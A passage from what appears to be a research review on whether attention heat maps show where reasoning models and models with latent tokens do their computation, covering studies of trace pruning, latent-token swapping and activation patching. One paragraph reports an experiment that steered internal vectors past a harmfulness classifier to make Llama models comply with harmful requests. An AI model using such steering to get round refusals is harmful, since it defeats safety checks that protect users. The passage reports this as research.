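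Across seven models, direct answers depended mainly on the last few letters. After a reasoning trace, answers depended almost equally on letters at every position. Xue and colleagues measured attention at the answer position in four of the models, using the heads that attend most to the letters. With or without a trace, these heads attended mostly to the first and last letters. Answers given after a trace therefore depended on middle letters that the answer position hardly attended to.

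A few traces suggest how this happens. The researchers divided them into phases of reviewing the task, counting, preparing the answer and sometimes rechecking. During counting, attention moved through the original letters in order. In one trace from Gemma-4-E2B, it went through them again as the model rechecked its count, while a trace from Qwen3.5-4B had one pass and no recheck. At the final answer, part of the attention went to the counts and conclusions in the trace. A heat map of the answer alone would miss the counting phase, when the model read most of the evidence.

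The trace grew much more with the number of letters than with how close the two counts were, which fits this account. But Xue and colleagues did not test the trace causally, though they propose changing the written counts, or disrupting attention to them, to see whether the answer changes too. Without such a test, it remains possible that the model already has a count when the last letter arrives and that the trace only helps it use that count. Attention would also move through the letters in order if the model were just copying them out, much as the diagonal in answer tokens can come from retelling the trace.

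### Deleting steps that get little attention

In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) delete low-attention reasoning while the model is still working. Every 100 or 200 tokens, they insert a message saying that time is up and asking for a one-sentence summary, and then add the marker that ends the trace. They measure how much the marker attends to each earlier reasoning token. They then divide the trace into steps at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and remove tokens from the key-value cache, starting with the steps that get the least attention. Finally, they remove the inserted message and let the model continue.

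Average accuracy over six maths benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4% for R1-Qwen-7B and from 52.6% to 55.9% for R1-Llama-8B. The cache shrank by an average of only 3% and 1%. Choi and colleagues think the deleted steps had been distracting the model.

They also tried other deletion rules with R1-Qwen-7B on two years of AIME, a maths competition:

| What the method deletes | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
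|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| Random tokens | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Tokens with the least accumulated attention (H2O) | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Tokens from low-attention steps (*Think Clearly*) | 46.7% | 36.7% |

Each year has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. *Think Clearly* solved three more problems than random deletion in 2024 and one more in 2025. In 2025, random deletion alone accounted for three of the four extra problems solved. These differences are too small to establish that attention is a good guide to what to delete.

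A larger test used R1-Qwen-1.5B on the 500 problems of MATH-500, where it scored 42.6% with a full cache. With half the cache, it scored 40.2% under *Think Clearly* and 39.4% under StreamingLLM, which keeps only the earliest and most recent tokens. With a quarter of the cache, the scores were 36.0% and 35.4%. Choosing tokens by position therefore worked almost as well as choosing them by attention. *Think Clearly* also lost more than six points at the smaller cache size, so some of the tokens it deleted were still useful.

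### Training a model to write less

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FROST*, also start from the idea that low-attention sentences are dispensable, but they don't find such sentences and delete them. They change the attention formula and then fine-tune the model on worked maths solutions:

$$\text{Softmax}_1(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

On four maths benchmarks, the average accuracy of Phi-4-Reasoning rose from 44.7% to 51.7%, while its responses shrank from 1,414 to 450 tokens. The same fine-tuning with ordinary softmax gave 42.3% and 1,596 tokens, so the new formula made a large difference. Luo and colleagues report that, averaged over three models, token use fell by 69.7% and accuracy rose by 26.7% in relative terms. Most of that accuracy gain comes from Magistral-Small, which started at 21%. The gains ranged from 2.5 to 12.2 percentage points.

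The paper explains the result by saying that the formula suppresses low weights and preserves high ones, but for a given set of scores, adding 1 to the denominator shrinks every weight in the row by the same factor, so the ratios between weights stay the same. The proof also assumes that the weights sum to 1, which is not true of this formula. Something in the fine-tuning must have taught the model to write less, and it may have little to do with which sentences had low attention before.

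Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may sometimes remove steps that matter despite their low attention. They compare it with other ways of shortening traces and with other attention formulas, but not with removing random steps, so we can't tell from the gains how well low attention identifies reasoning that isn't needed.

### Hiding old search results

Search agents are language models that look things up and read pages over many turns. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid search results more than about five turns old but kept all the agent's reasoning. The agent could reopen hidden pages. The rule uses only a result's age, but the researchers also measured attention to see why it works.

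Search results and pages made up more than 85% of the text but received only 25.6% of the attention at the start of each reasoning step, while the agent's earlier reasoning received 53.7%. Most of the attention to results went to the most recent ones, which suggests that hiding older results would do little harm.

It often helped. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, Qwen3.5-35B rose from 62.9% to 74.6% with the best search tool. GPT-OSS-120B stayed at about 79% on those questions and fell from 72.8% to 68.0% on GAIA, another benchmark.

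Although the score on BrowseComp-Plus didn't change, many individual answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, hiding old results corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, whereas for Qwen3.5-35B it corrected about three for each one it made wrong. When an answer became wrong, the agent had to search again and reopen pages, which used many more tokens. Hiding old results doesn't reliably save computation, since Qwen3.5-35B made 53.5 more tool calls per question.

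Zhang and colleagues didn't compare this rule with hiding random results or the least-attended ones, so it's unclear whether the gains came from choosing the right results to hide or just from having less text.

### Attention scores on single examples

*Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) has a clearer comparison with random removal, though for the different task of detecting when a model's final answer is false. Its method removes unhelpful steps from the finished trace and gives the rest to a detector.

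Each step in Qwen3-8B's traces for AIME problems was labelled as informative, irrelevant or repetitive. The average attention mass from the last token of the answer was 0.0065 for informative steps, 0.0021 for irrelevant ones and 0.0033 for repetitive ones. These masses are summed over all tokens in a step, which favours longer steps.

They then tested ways of choosing steps on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, where 50 is chance. Both detectors use the model's internal vectors, but only the second is trained on labelled answers.

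| Steps that the detector sees | Unsupervised detector (CCS) | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.6 | 80.4 |
| Random selection | 63.2 | 74.6 |
| Selection by attention | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| Selection by learned filter | 87.3 | 86.4 |

Attention did much better than random selection here, but Fang and colleagues still advise against using it directly. They warn that attention is a meaningful signal over many examples, but the scores in any one trace also vary with its length and structure. They instead train a filter on the most and least attended steps from many traces to tell the two groups apart by their internal vectors. The filter needs no attention scores for a new trace, and it beat direct selection by attention on all four detectors they tried.

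These results are about what helps a detector after the model has answered. A step could help the model find its answer and still make detection harder.

### Why a useful signal need not locate the computation

A method can benefit from using attention scores even when they are misleading about many individual steps. Suppose that 40% of high-attention steps and 10% of low-attention steps matter to the answer, and that there are equal numbers of each. Deleting 100 random steps would remove about 25 that matter, while deleting 100 low-attention steps would remove about 10, so pruning by attention is better. But someone who used a heat map to label the high-attention steps as important would be wrong about 60% of them, and would miss the low-attention steps that matter.

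Even a perfect ranking of usefulness would not show where the model does its reasoning. Suppose the crates trace contains "12 × 7 = 84" and, some lines later, "So there are 84 bottles". Later tokens can get the number by attending to the second sentence, so they may attend little to the first. Fang and colleagues found that steps receive little attention when a later step covers their content. A pruning method could delete the first sentence and keep the second without harming the answer, even though the model did the multiplication in the first.

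Deleting tokens from the cache also leaves their earlier effects in place. By the time *Think Clearly* removes a step, the tokens that follow it may already have copied information from it. If accuracy doesn't drop, tokens generated after the deletion don't need to read the deleted positions directly, but the step may still have been essential when the model wrote it.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't show where the model does the computation. Extra credit for the token 84 changes the probability of writing 84 at the equals sign by adjusting any part of the network that contributed to that prediction. The training could therefore help wherever the model did the multiplication, even if that was while reading the question.

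Varying the time of deletion would give better evidence. An experimenter could block access to the stored keys and values of "12 × 7" just before the model processes the equals sign in one run, and just after it writes 84 in another. If only the earlier block led to a wrong final answer, the model needed those tokens to produce 84 but not to use 84 afterwards. Pruning every 200 tokens mostly tests deletion after the result has been written.

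## Attention to latent tokens in language models

A latent token has no word at its position, so readers can't judge whether it is useful by reading it. Researchers have therefore used attention as a sign that a model relies on its latent tokens. Reliance on latent tokens is easier to test than reliance on a written trace, because there are usually only a handful of latent tokens and an experimenter can remove or replace them all. In several such tests, attention was a poor guide to what the answer depended on.

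### How Coconut, CODI and MUX train latent tokens

All three methods train the model on problems with written solutions. Coconut replaces the written steps with latent tokens in stages, while CODI trains the model so that its internal state just before the answer matches its state after written reasoning. Neither specifies what any single latent token should contain.

MUX gives each latent token a target. Suleymanzade and colleagues match each step of the written solution to one latent token and turn the step into a probability distribution over the model's vocabulary. For a step with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_S$, the target probability of vocabulary token $v$ is

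$$p(v) = \sum_{j:\,r_j=v}\alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\rho^{\,j-1}}{\sum_{k=1}^{S}\rho^{\,k-1}}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the step "12 × 7 = 84" gives its five tokens probabilities of 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16. Training adjusts the latent vector until the model's output layer converts it into roughly these probabilities. Because earlier tokens get higher probabilities, "7 × 12 = 84" has a different target, and one could in principle recover the whole step from the probabilities. With equal weights, the two targets would be identical. MUX also matches internal states before the answer, as CODI does.

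MUX's latent tokens are much easier to read than CODI's. The five vocabulary tokens that best match a MUX latent token include, on average, 68.6% of the tokens in the corresponding written step, compared with 12.5% for CODI. MUX trains its latent tokens to have this property, so the overlap doesn't show whether the model uses their content when it answers.

### More attention in MUX than in CODI

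Suleymanzade and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with MUX and with CODI on the same grade-school word problems, using six latent tokens, and recorded last-layer attention at the five tokens that lead into the answer. Over those five tokens, the MUX model attended more to its latent tokens than the CODI model did to its own on 85.1% of test problems. At the colon, the last of the five, it did so on 91.8%. Average lift at the colon was 0.54 for MUX and 0.30 for CODI. They infer that MUX uses its latent reasoning more effectively when it produces the answer.

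MUX and CODI both have six latent tokens in the same place, so neither the number of tokens nor their position can explain why lift at the colon was nearly twice as high in MUX. But MUX's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 56.7% against CODI's 55.6%. If the extra attention does reflect extra use of the latent tokens, that use didn't improve accuracy much.

Looking only at the last layer is a weakness, because anything a head reads there can pass through only one more feed-forward network before the model picks a token. Heads in earlier layers must read any information that needs further processing.

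Suleymanzade and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the attention pattern. They prove that latent tokens close enough to the training targets will attract more attention than the question does if the targets themselves would, but they don't prove that the targets would. They also prove that CODI's training alone can't guarantee any particular amount of attention to latent tokens. If some mixture of the question's value vectors already produces the internal state that CODI trains for, the model can reach almost the same state with 1% of its attention on the latent tokens.

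This second proof also weakens their inference from attention. If a model can reach nearly the same state whether it attends to its latent tokens a little or more, we can't tell from the amount of attention how much those tokens contribute. A more direct test would be to swap the latent tokens between two problems and measure how often each model's answer changes to match the swapped-in tokens. If MUX relies on its latent tokens more than CODI does, its answers should change this way more often.

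### Attention in models with no latent training

Aswal and colleagues added the comparison that the MUX test lacks, with models that never learned to use latent tokens. They worked with GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B on two tasks. One was grade-school arithmetic. The other was a graph task in which the model follows a chain of statements such as "every A is a B" to find which category something belongs to. Besides Coconut and CODI, they tested:

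- the base model, with no training on the task;
- a model trained to write its reasoning out;
- a pause-token model, which goes through Coconut's curriculum but fills the latent positions with learned placeholder vectors instead of feeding its own output back;
- a mixed-stage version of Coconut, which sometimes trains on examples from other stages of the curriculum.

The researchers measured attention mass at the token that starts the answer, averaged over all heads and layers. The base model and the written-reasoning model had no latent tokens, so the researchers inserted some. Both models attended substantially to them, although base GPT-2 solves only 1.4% of the arithmetic problems and 2.4% of the graph problems. In Llama, both attended to the inserted tokens more than Coconut and CODI attended to their own latent tokens.

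A likely reason is that latent tokens sit just before the answer, and many heads favour recent positions. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) even reports that a visual reasoning model attended more to its latent positions when they held only zeros. The MUX comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so we can't tell whether either method raised attention to latent tokens.

Other evidence for latent reasoning also appears in the pause-token GPT-2, which never feeds its output back. When Coconut's developers decoded its latent tokens on graph problems, they found probability spread over several candidate paths and then concentrating on the right one, as in a breadth-first search. The pause-token model shows the same pattern. On arithmetic, researchers read intermediate results out of CODI's latent tokens. The pause-token model's positions match the correct intermediate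 results more often overall than CODI's do, yet it solves 26.4% of the problems and CODI solves 41.8%.

### Removing the latent tokens

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent tokens at test time. They report attention mostly in plots, so the table describes it only as high or low.

| Model | Task | Attention to latent tokens | Accuracy with them | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
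| GPT-2, pause tokens | Graph | High | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | Graph | Low | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | Arithmetic | High | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | Arithmetic | High | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-2, mixed-stage Coconut | Arithmetic | High | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama, pause tokens | Arithmetic | High | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama, Coconut | Arithmetic | Low | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama, CODI | Arithmetic | Low | 44.6% | 23.5% |

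Attention and dependence agree in some rows, such as GPT-2 Coconut on both tasks. They differ in the first row, where the pause-token model attends to positions it doesn't need, and in the last two rows, where Llama attends little to its latent tokens but loses 21 percentage points without them.

The answer can depend on the latent tokens even when average attention to them is low, because a few of Llama-3.2-1B's 512 heads may carry all the information required. Later answer tokens can also attend to the latent tokens, which a measurement at only the first answer position misses.

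Some of the drop in accuracy when Coconut loses its latent tokens probably comes from the unfamiliar situation, because the model has to answer where it has learned to expect latent tokens. Suleymanzade and colleagues quote accuracies of 19.1% for GPT-2 and 30.9% for Llama when these same base models are trained to answer such problems directly. Without its latent tokens, Coconut does much worse than that with both models.

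The mixed-stage model's improvement may have a similar explanation. Some of its training examples probably still contained written steps, so without latent tokens it may have gone back to writing out its reasoning. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the GPT-2 model trained on written reasoning.

Activation patching helps to separate the content of the latent tokens from their mere presence. Aswal and colleagues patched vectors from a run on one problem into a run on a second problem with a different answer, and scored each patch by

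$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where each KL term measures how far the predictions are from those of the first run. If the second problem moves the predictions 4 units away and the patch brings them back to 1 unit, the score is 0.75.

Patching all the latent tokens together recovered much of the original arithmetic prediction in Llama's CODI model, but almost none of it in Llama's Coconut model. Coconut may therefore need something at those positions but depend little on its content. CODI is the better example of a model that attends little to its latent tokens but still depends on them, because its answers change with their content.

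### Influence as a matter of degree

According to Aswal and colleagues, a latent token can influence a model's answer a little, a lot, or only under some conditions, even when the model can answer without it. They therefore think it is the wrong question to ask whether a model uses or bypasses its latent tokens, as earlier studies of latent reasoning tended to do.

They also ran a finer version of the patching experiment. On graph problems, patching the full residual stream at latent positions had no measurable effect, but patching only the output of attention layers had a small one.

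The researchers also looked for the directions in each latent vector to which the model's loss is most sensitive. GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, but in Coconut about 12 directions accounted for 95% of this sensitivity on graph problems, and about 127 did on arithmetic. Erasing these directions reduced arithmetic accuracy in all the models, while erasing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. On graph problems, erasing them did not reduce accuracy, but making them up to 100 times larger changed the pause-token and Coconut models' answers significantly more often than enlarging random directions did.

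The arithmetic result is good evidence that the latent tokens influence answers in normal operation. The amplification result is weaker evidence, because a vector 100 times its usual size is far outside anything the model has processed. It shows that the latent tokens could change an answer, but not that they do so on ordinary problems.

### When a CODI model has its intermediate result

Liang and Pan describe a model that clearly reads its latent tokens but computes the intermediate result before it reaches them. They trained a small CODI model, with three layers and two attention heads per layer, on chains of modular arithmetic. Each step multiplies the running result by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 7, 12 and 3, the intermediate result is 7 × 12 + 1 = 85, which leaves a remainder of 35, and the answer is 35 × 3 + 1 = 106, which leaves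 6. Between the inputs and the answer, the sequence has a start marker, six latent tokens and an end marker.

They used attention knockout on problems the model normally solves. When the answer position could not attend to the latent tokens or either marker, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing. They then restored attention to these positions one at a time.

Another experiment paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results. It replaced the internal vectors at one position with those from the partner problem and measured how often the model then gave the partner's answer.

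| Position | Accuracy when only this position is visible | Switches to the partner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Latent token 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Latent token 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Latent token 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Latent token 6 | 28% | 0% |
| End marker | 4% | 0% |

Latent tokens 3 and 4 alone gave 94% and 80%. Any one of the first four is therefore enough for most answers, so the model stores the intermediate result in several places. Replacing a late latent token has no effect, even though that token can support some answers alone, because the earlier tokens already hold the original value and the answer position can read it from them.

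By contrast, replacing the start marker's vectors nearly always changes the answer, even though the answer position can't get the result from the marker directly. A simple classifier can read the intermediate result from the marker's vector after the second layer, and when the second input is changed, patching that vector restores every answer. The model has therefore computed the intermediate result, 35, before it processes its first latent token.

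The latent tokens still help by making the intermediate value available earlier. In a three-layer model, later positions can read a value that appears after layer 2 only in layer 3, which is probably too late to combine it with the last input. Feeding the marker's final vector back as the first latent token supplies 35 at the bottom of the network, so the answer position can read it in an earlier layer. Several heads at the answer position attend directly to the last input, and when that input is changed, patching the latent tokens never restores the original answer. The final multiplication therefore takes place at the answer position.

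A reader who assumed that an attention heat map of the answer position shows where the model calculates would place the first multiplication too late and miss the second.

The six latent tokens do not correspond to six steps of reasoning either. In chains of four or more operations, Liang and Pan could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate results. The arithmetic partly explains this. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible values, so most information about earlier steps no longer affects the answer. Information is lost in this way for 29 of the multipliers from 1 to 49. With a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, no multiplier loses information, but accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate results could no longer be decoded.

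### Swapping and perturbing Coconut's latent tokens

Larger Coconut models can be much less sensitive to their latent tokens. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on artificial logic problems, with either written reasoning or five latent tokens. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and swapped the reasoning between questions.

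| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before and after | Latent tokens: accuracy before and after | Answers changed, written | Answers changed, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

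Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent tokens are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning. The accuracy figures support this, but the last column suggests that the tokens have some influence on the answers. Almost a quarter of Falcon's answers changed, though the gains and losses largely cancelled out. This fits the view that influence is a matter of degree.

The choice of task also favours their conclusion. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, but these models had learned to use latent tokens on logic problems. By contrast, the GPT-2 and Llama models that depended on latent tokens for arithmetic had been trained on arithmetic.

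Their other main experiment tried to make the models comply with harmful requests. For each layer, they trained a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then shifted the model's internal vectors just far enough for the classifier to label them harmless. Shifting the written reasoning made Llama 3 comply with 50% of requests and Llama 2 with 58%, while shifting the latent tokens made them comply with 5% and 0%. In Qwen the two figures were similar, at 12% and 10%. In Falcon, shifting every token worked only 9% of the time, so its 0% for latent tokens is weak evidence about their role.

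This comparison may also be uneven because a written trace can run to dozens of tokens, and shifting all of them is a larger intervention than shifting five. Shifting only five written tokens would be a fairer control.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a Coconut model can learn to answer from a hint. They trained Llama 3 on questions preceded by passages that pointed towards the right answer without stating it. Accuracy was close to 100% with such hints, 13% without them and almost zero when the hints pointed to a wrong answer. Reliance on hints rose sharply in the second round of training, when latent tokens first appeared, and the researchers attribute the rise to those tokens. But the second round also gave the model more practice with the hints. Training a model on the same passages with written reasoning throughout would distinguish between the two explanations.

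### Latent tokens in a chess model

Latent tokens can also improve a model during training without carrying much information when the model answers. Kshirsagar argues that this happened in a chess model based on Qwen3-14B. The model first learned from 12,002 positions, each with a good move and an explanation in five fixed sections. A Coconut-style curriculum then replaced the sections with latent tokens one at a time. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded good moves and gave the lowest score to illegal moves and false claims of checkmate.

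Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned in words. It also eliminated false claims of checkmate, but it didn't make the model better at finding the best move.

Kshirsagar ran the same interventions before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing every latent token with random noise or one fixed vector made no difference, while removing the tokens made performance slightly worse, even when padding restored the original length. A repeat on ten times as many positions, using only the final model, gave the same ranking. If a fixed vector works as well as the model's own latent tokens, the choice of a legal move can't depend much on what those tokens contain.

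All-zero vectors were the exception, cutting legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. The fixed-vector result suggests that this drop occurred because the network can't handle an input of zeros, so the drop isn't strong evidence that the model relies on its latent tokens.

Reinforcement learning thus seems to have made the model more robust to damaged latent tokens without making it use their content. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement lies mainly in the model's weights. About 86% of the change in those weights, measured by its squared size, was in the feed-forward networks and 14% was in the attention layers. An uneven split is unsurprising because feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, but it means that most of what the model learned at this stage is in a part of the network that attention maps don't show.

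## Attention to latent tokens in vision-language models

A vision-language model divides an image into small patches, converts them into image tokens, and attends to these much as it attends to words. Some visual problems are awkward to reason through in words. For example, deciding whether one shape is a rotated copy of another would be easier with a picture of the rotated shape. Researchers design visual latent tokens to hold this kind of intermediate picture, which the model can attend to before it answers. The model outputs a start marker, a few latent tokens, and an end marker, then continues in words.

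Most methods train on problems that come with a helper image, such as a crop of the part that matters. An image encoder turns the helper image into target vectors $z^*$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(\hat z_k,\, z^*_k)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, is the average distance $d$ between the model's $K$ latent tokens $\hat z_k$ and their targets. But the original image stays in the cache, so the model can answer from the image tokens without using the latent ones.

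### A model that has to use its latent tokens

*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which attention and dependence agree. Its method, LIVR, adds 16 learned latent tokens after the question and needs no helper images. In the first four of ten passes through the training data, the question and answer tokens can't attend to the image, so any image information the answer needs has to go through the latent tokens. The last six passes use normal attention. A matched control has the same 16 tokens but trains with normal attention throughout.

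They compared the two versions of Qwen3-VL-4B on 122 questions that ask which of two boxes fits an object better:

| Measure | LIVR | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from answer tokens to latent tokens | 0.076 | 0.028 |
| Accuracy | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy without the latent tokens | 76.2% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy when only latent tokens can attend to the image | 70.5% | 43.4% |

The attention figures are averages over all heads and layers. Each figure must be the total attention on all 16 tokens, because 16 separate weights of 0.076 would add up to more than 1.

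LIVR attends more to its latent tokens than the control does, and it loses nine correct answers without them, while the control loses none. Attention therefore agrees with the effect of removing the tokens, but only across two models on one task. The control also still gives 2.8% of its attention to its latent tokens, and that figure alone would not have shown that they were useless.

The last row shows that LIVR's latent tokens can carry information about the image, since the model does no better than guessing without that information. The comparison with the control is less fair, because only LIVR was trained to answer without direct access to the image.

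### Replacing the latent tokens

Attention and dependence come apart in models that learned from helper images. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* tests four of them by replacing their latent tokens with vectors from an unrelated image, random noise or zeros, or by skipping them. The table shows accuracy on V\*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photographs:

| Model | Own latent tokens | Unrelated image | Noise | Zeros | None |
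|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 80% | 81% | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| LanteRn | 72% | 71% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Monet | 82% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| ILVR | 63% | 61% | 60% | 65% | 46% |

The researchers argue that a model doesn't need the content of its latent tokens if it does as well with at least one uninformative replacement for them. They tested six versions of these models on three benchmarks. In all 18 cases, the model's own latent tokens failed to significantly outperform at least one replacement.

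ILVR therefore probably dropped to 46% because it needs something in those positions, not because it needs the right content. An earlier version of Monet behaved similarly on GQA, a set of multi-step questions about images. It scored 70.2% with its own latent tokens and 69.8% with vectors from an unrelated image, but only 33.8% with zeros.

Better latent tokens didn't help much either. On VisCoT, a dataset with helper images, the researchers gave each model the vectors it should have produced. LVR, LanteRn and Monet then scored 77%, 83% and 86%, compared with 78%, 82% and 85% with the best-scoring uninformative replacement.

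Attention was misleading in these models, because they attended more to zeros than to their own latent tokens. LVR's answer tokens gave 1.8% of their attention to its own latent tokens and 2.8% to zeros in the same positions. The figures were 1.1% and 1.6% for Monet, and 0.2% and 1.4% for a version of LanteRn.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*. When they set all of Monet's latent tokens to the same vector, accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\*, from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench-4K and from 46.9% to 46.2% on MME-RealWorld-Lite. On a task that involves planning routes around obstacles, the final version of another model, Mirage, scored 77.0% with its own latent tokens, 77.2% with one fixed vector and 76.2% with noise. Its score fell to 35.5% with values close to zero, but the model had started repeating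 itself, so the drop is weak evidence about the content of the tokens.

They also found that the latent tokens were nearly the same for different images and questions. Replacing them with one shared vector therefore changes little, which weakens the evidence from the fixed-vector test but not from the noise test.

For comparison, Li, Chen and colleagues trained a model to describe the helper image in words. When they rewrote these descriptions to support a wrong answer, accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. They conclude that written descriptions affect the answer much more than latent tokens do. The two tests aren't equivalent, though, because unlike noise, the rewritten text supports a particular wrong answer. A fairer test would swap in latent tokens from a question with a different answer.

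### Training with part of the image masked

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* traces the problem to the training data. If the helper image is a crop of a photograph that the model can already attend to, the latent tokens add nothing, so training doesn't push the model to use them.

To test this, the researchers retrained LanteRn with the relevant region of each photograph masked, but left the helper image intact. They then compared latent tokens made from the correct helper image with uninformative ones:

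| Latent tokens | Ordinary training | Training with masked images |
|---|---|---|
| From the correct helper image | 79% | 75% |
| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |

The model trained on masked images lost 14 to 16 percentage points when the content of its latent tokens was wrong. Blocking the direct route from the image to the answer made the model depend on these tokens, as with LIVR's bottleneck.

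Masking makes the task artificial, so the researchers also built one in which the whole input is visible and the helper image supplies an intermediate step. The model is given two Tetris-like shapes, one a rotated copy of the other, and has to apply the same rotation to a third. The helper image shows the third shape after rotation. With latent tokens from this image, LanteRn scored 86%, compared with 25–30% for uninformative ones and 25% for guessing. With latent tokens it produced itself, it scored only 33%, so it had learned to use an intermediate image but not to produce one.

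### Latent tokens and their markers

In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the latent tokens from the markers around them. They studied two versions each of ILVR, Monet and their own method, MVH. MVH trains its latent tokens on a summary of the whole image plus details relevant to the question, so these tokens should be especially likely to hold useful visual content.

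Replacing that content changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points in any version. Guo and colleagues also inserted latent tokens from one question into another with a different answer. The models switched to the first question's answer in only 5.3–12.7% of cases, which they compare with a 25% chance level. That baseline is too high, because a model that ignores the inserted tokens doesn't choose at random. If it gets 70% of questions right and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, it picks any particular wrong option 10% of the time. The observed rates are about what we'd expect if the inserted tokens had no effect.

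The markers mattered much more. Guo and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens and markers but incorrectly with both removed. With the markers alone, most versions of MVH and ILVR still solved 78–100% of these questions. Setting the markers' vectors to zero cut accuracy by 59 and 65 points in the first versions of MVH and ILVR, because the models kept starting new latent steps without finishing. The markers had little effect in Monet, so this isn't a general property of visual latent tokens.

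### Moving attention within the image

In layers 25 to 27 of MVH and ILVR, attention to the image is much more concentrated at latent tokens than at answer tokens. Guo and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is higher when attention is spread over more image patches. The largest differences in entropy between latent and answer tokens ranged from 1.90 to 2.43. If they used natural logarithms, a difference of 2 is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about one-seventh as many patches.

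This looks like a close inspection of the relevant part of the image, and the result of that inspection might help the model answer. To find out, they changed the attention distribution itself. They removed the latent tokens and markers, then changed where the answer tokens attended within the image, in the layers with the largest gaps. The total attention on the image stayed the same. In symbols, the new weight on patch $j$ is

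$$A'_{t,j} = q_j \sum_{i\in I} A_{t,i}$$

where $I$ is the set of image tokens, $A_{t,i}$ is the original weight from answer token $t$ to patch $i$, and the values of $q_j$ sum to 1. They tried three choices of $q$:

- the transplant, which copies the model's own pattern from its latent steps;
- the sharp-random pattern, which is equally concentrated but on random patches;
- the oracle pattern, which puts the attention on the patches that contain the answer.

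Suppose an answer token gives 0.20 of its attention to an image of 100 patches, with 0.002 on each. A transplant might put 0.05 on each of four patches around a street sign. The matching sharp-random pattern would put 0.05 on each of four patches elsewhere, such as in the sky. If the model benefits from attending to the sign, the transplant should do better than the random pattern. If it benefits from any narrow focus, or from any disturbance of this size, the two should do equally well.

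The test used V\* questions that each model had answered correctly with latent tokens and incorrectly without them. The table shows how many of these questions each pattern recovered:

| Model | Questions | Transplant | Sharp-random | Oracle | Transplant minus sharp-random (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, supervised training only | 45 | 47% | 42% | 60% | +5 points (−6 to +16) |
| MVH, with reinforcement learning | 18 | 39% | 33% | 56% | +6 points (−11 to +23) |
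| ILVR, first stage | 78 | 36% | 33% | 49% | +3 points (−5 to +11) |

The transplant recovered 36–47% of the questions, and Guo and colleagues conclude that moving attention causally affects the answers. But the transplant recovered only one or two more questions per model than the sharp-random pattern did. They note that the samples are too small to show that the two patterns are equally good. The results are compatible with where attention goes having no benefit or a fairly large one.

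The sharp-random result also makes the 36–47% less impressive. The researchers selected only questions that the models get wrong without any change to attention, so any disturbance that changes some answers will correct a few. On questions with four options, guessing at random would correct 25%, and always switching to a different option at random would correct 33%. One could test for this effect by applying the same patterns to questions that the model already gets right and counting how many answers become wrong.

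The oracle pattern recovered 16 to 23 points more than the sharp-random one, so attending to the right place probably helps. But it still failed on 40–51% of the questions, so attention to the image explains only part of what the latent tokens and markers contribute. In a separate test on V\*, with different numbers of questions, the markers alone recovered every such question for all three models, so restoring two markers appears to do more than restoring the attention pattern of the latent steps.

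### Heat maps with and without written reasoning

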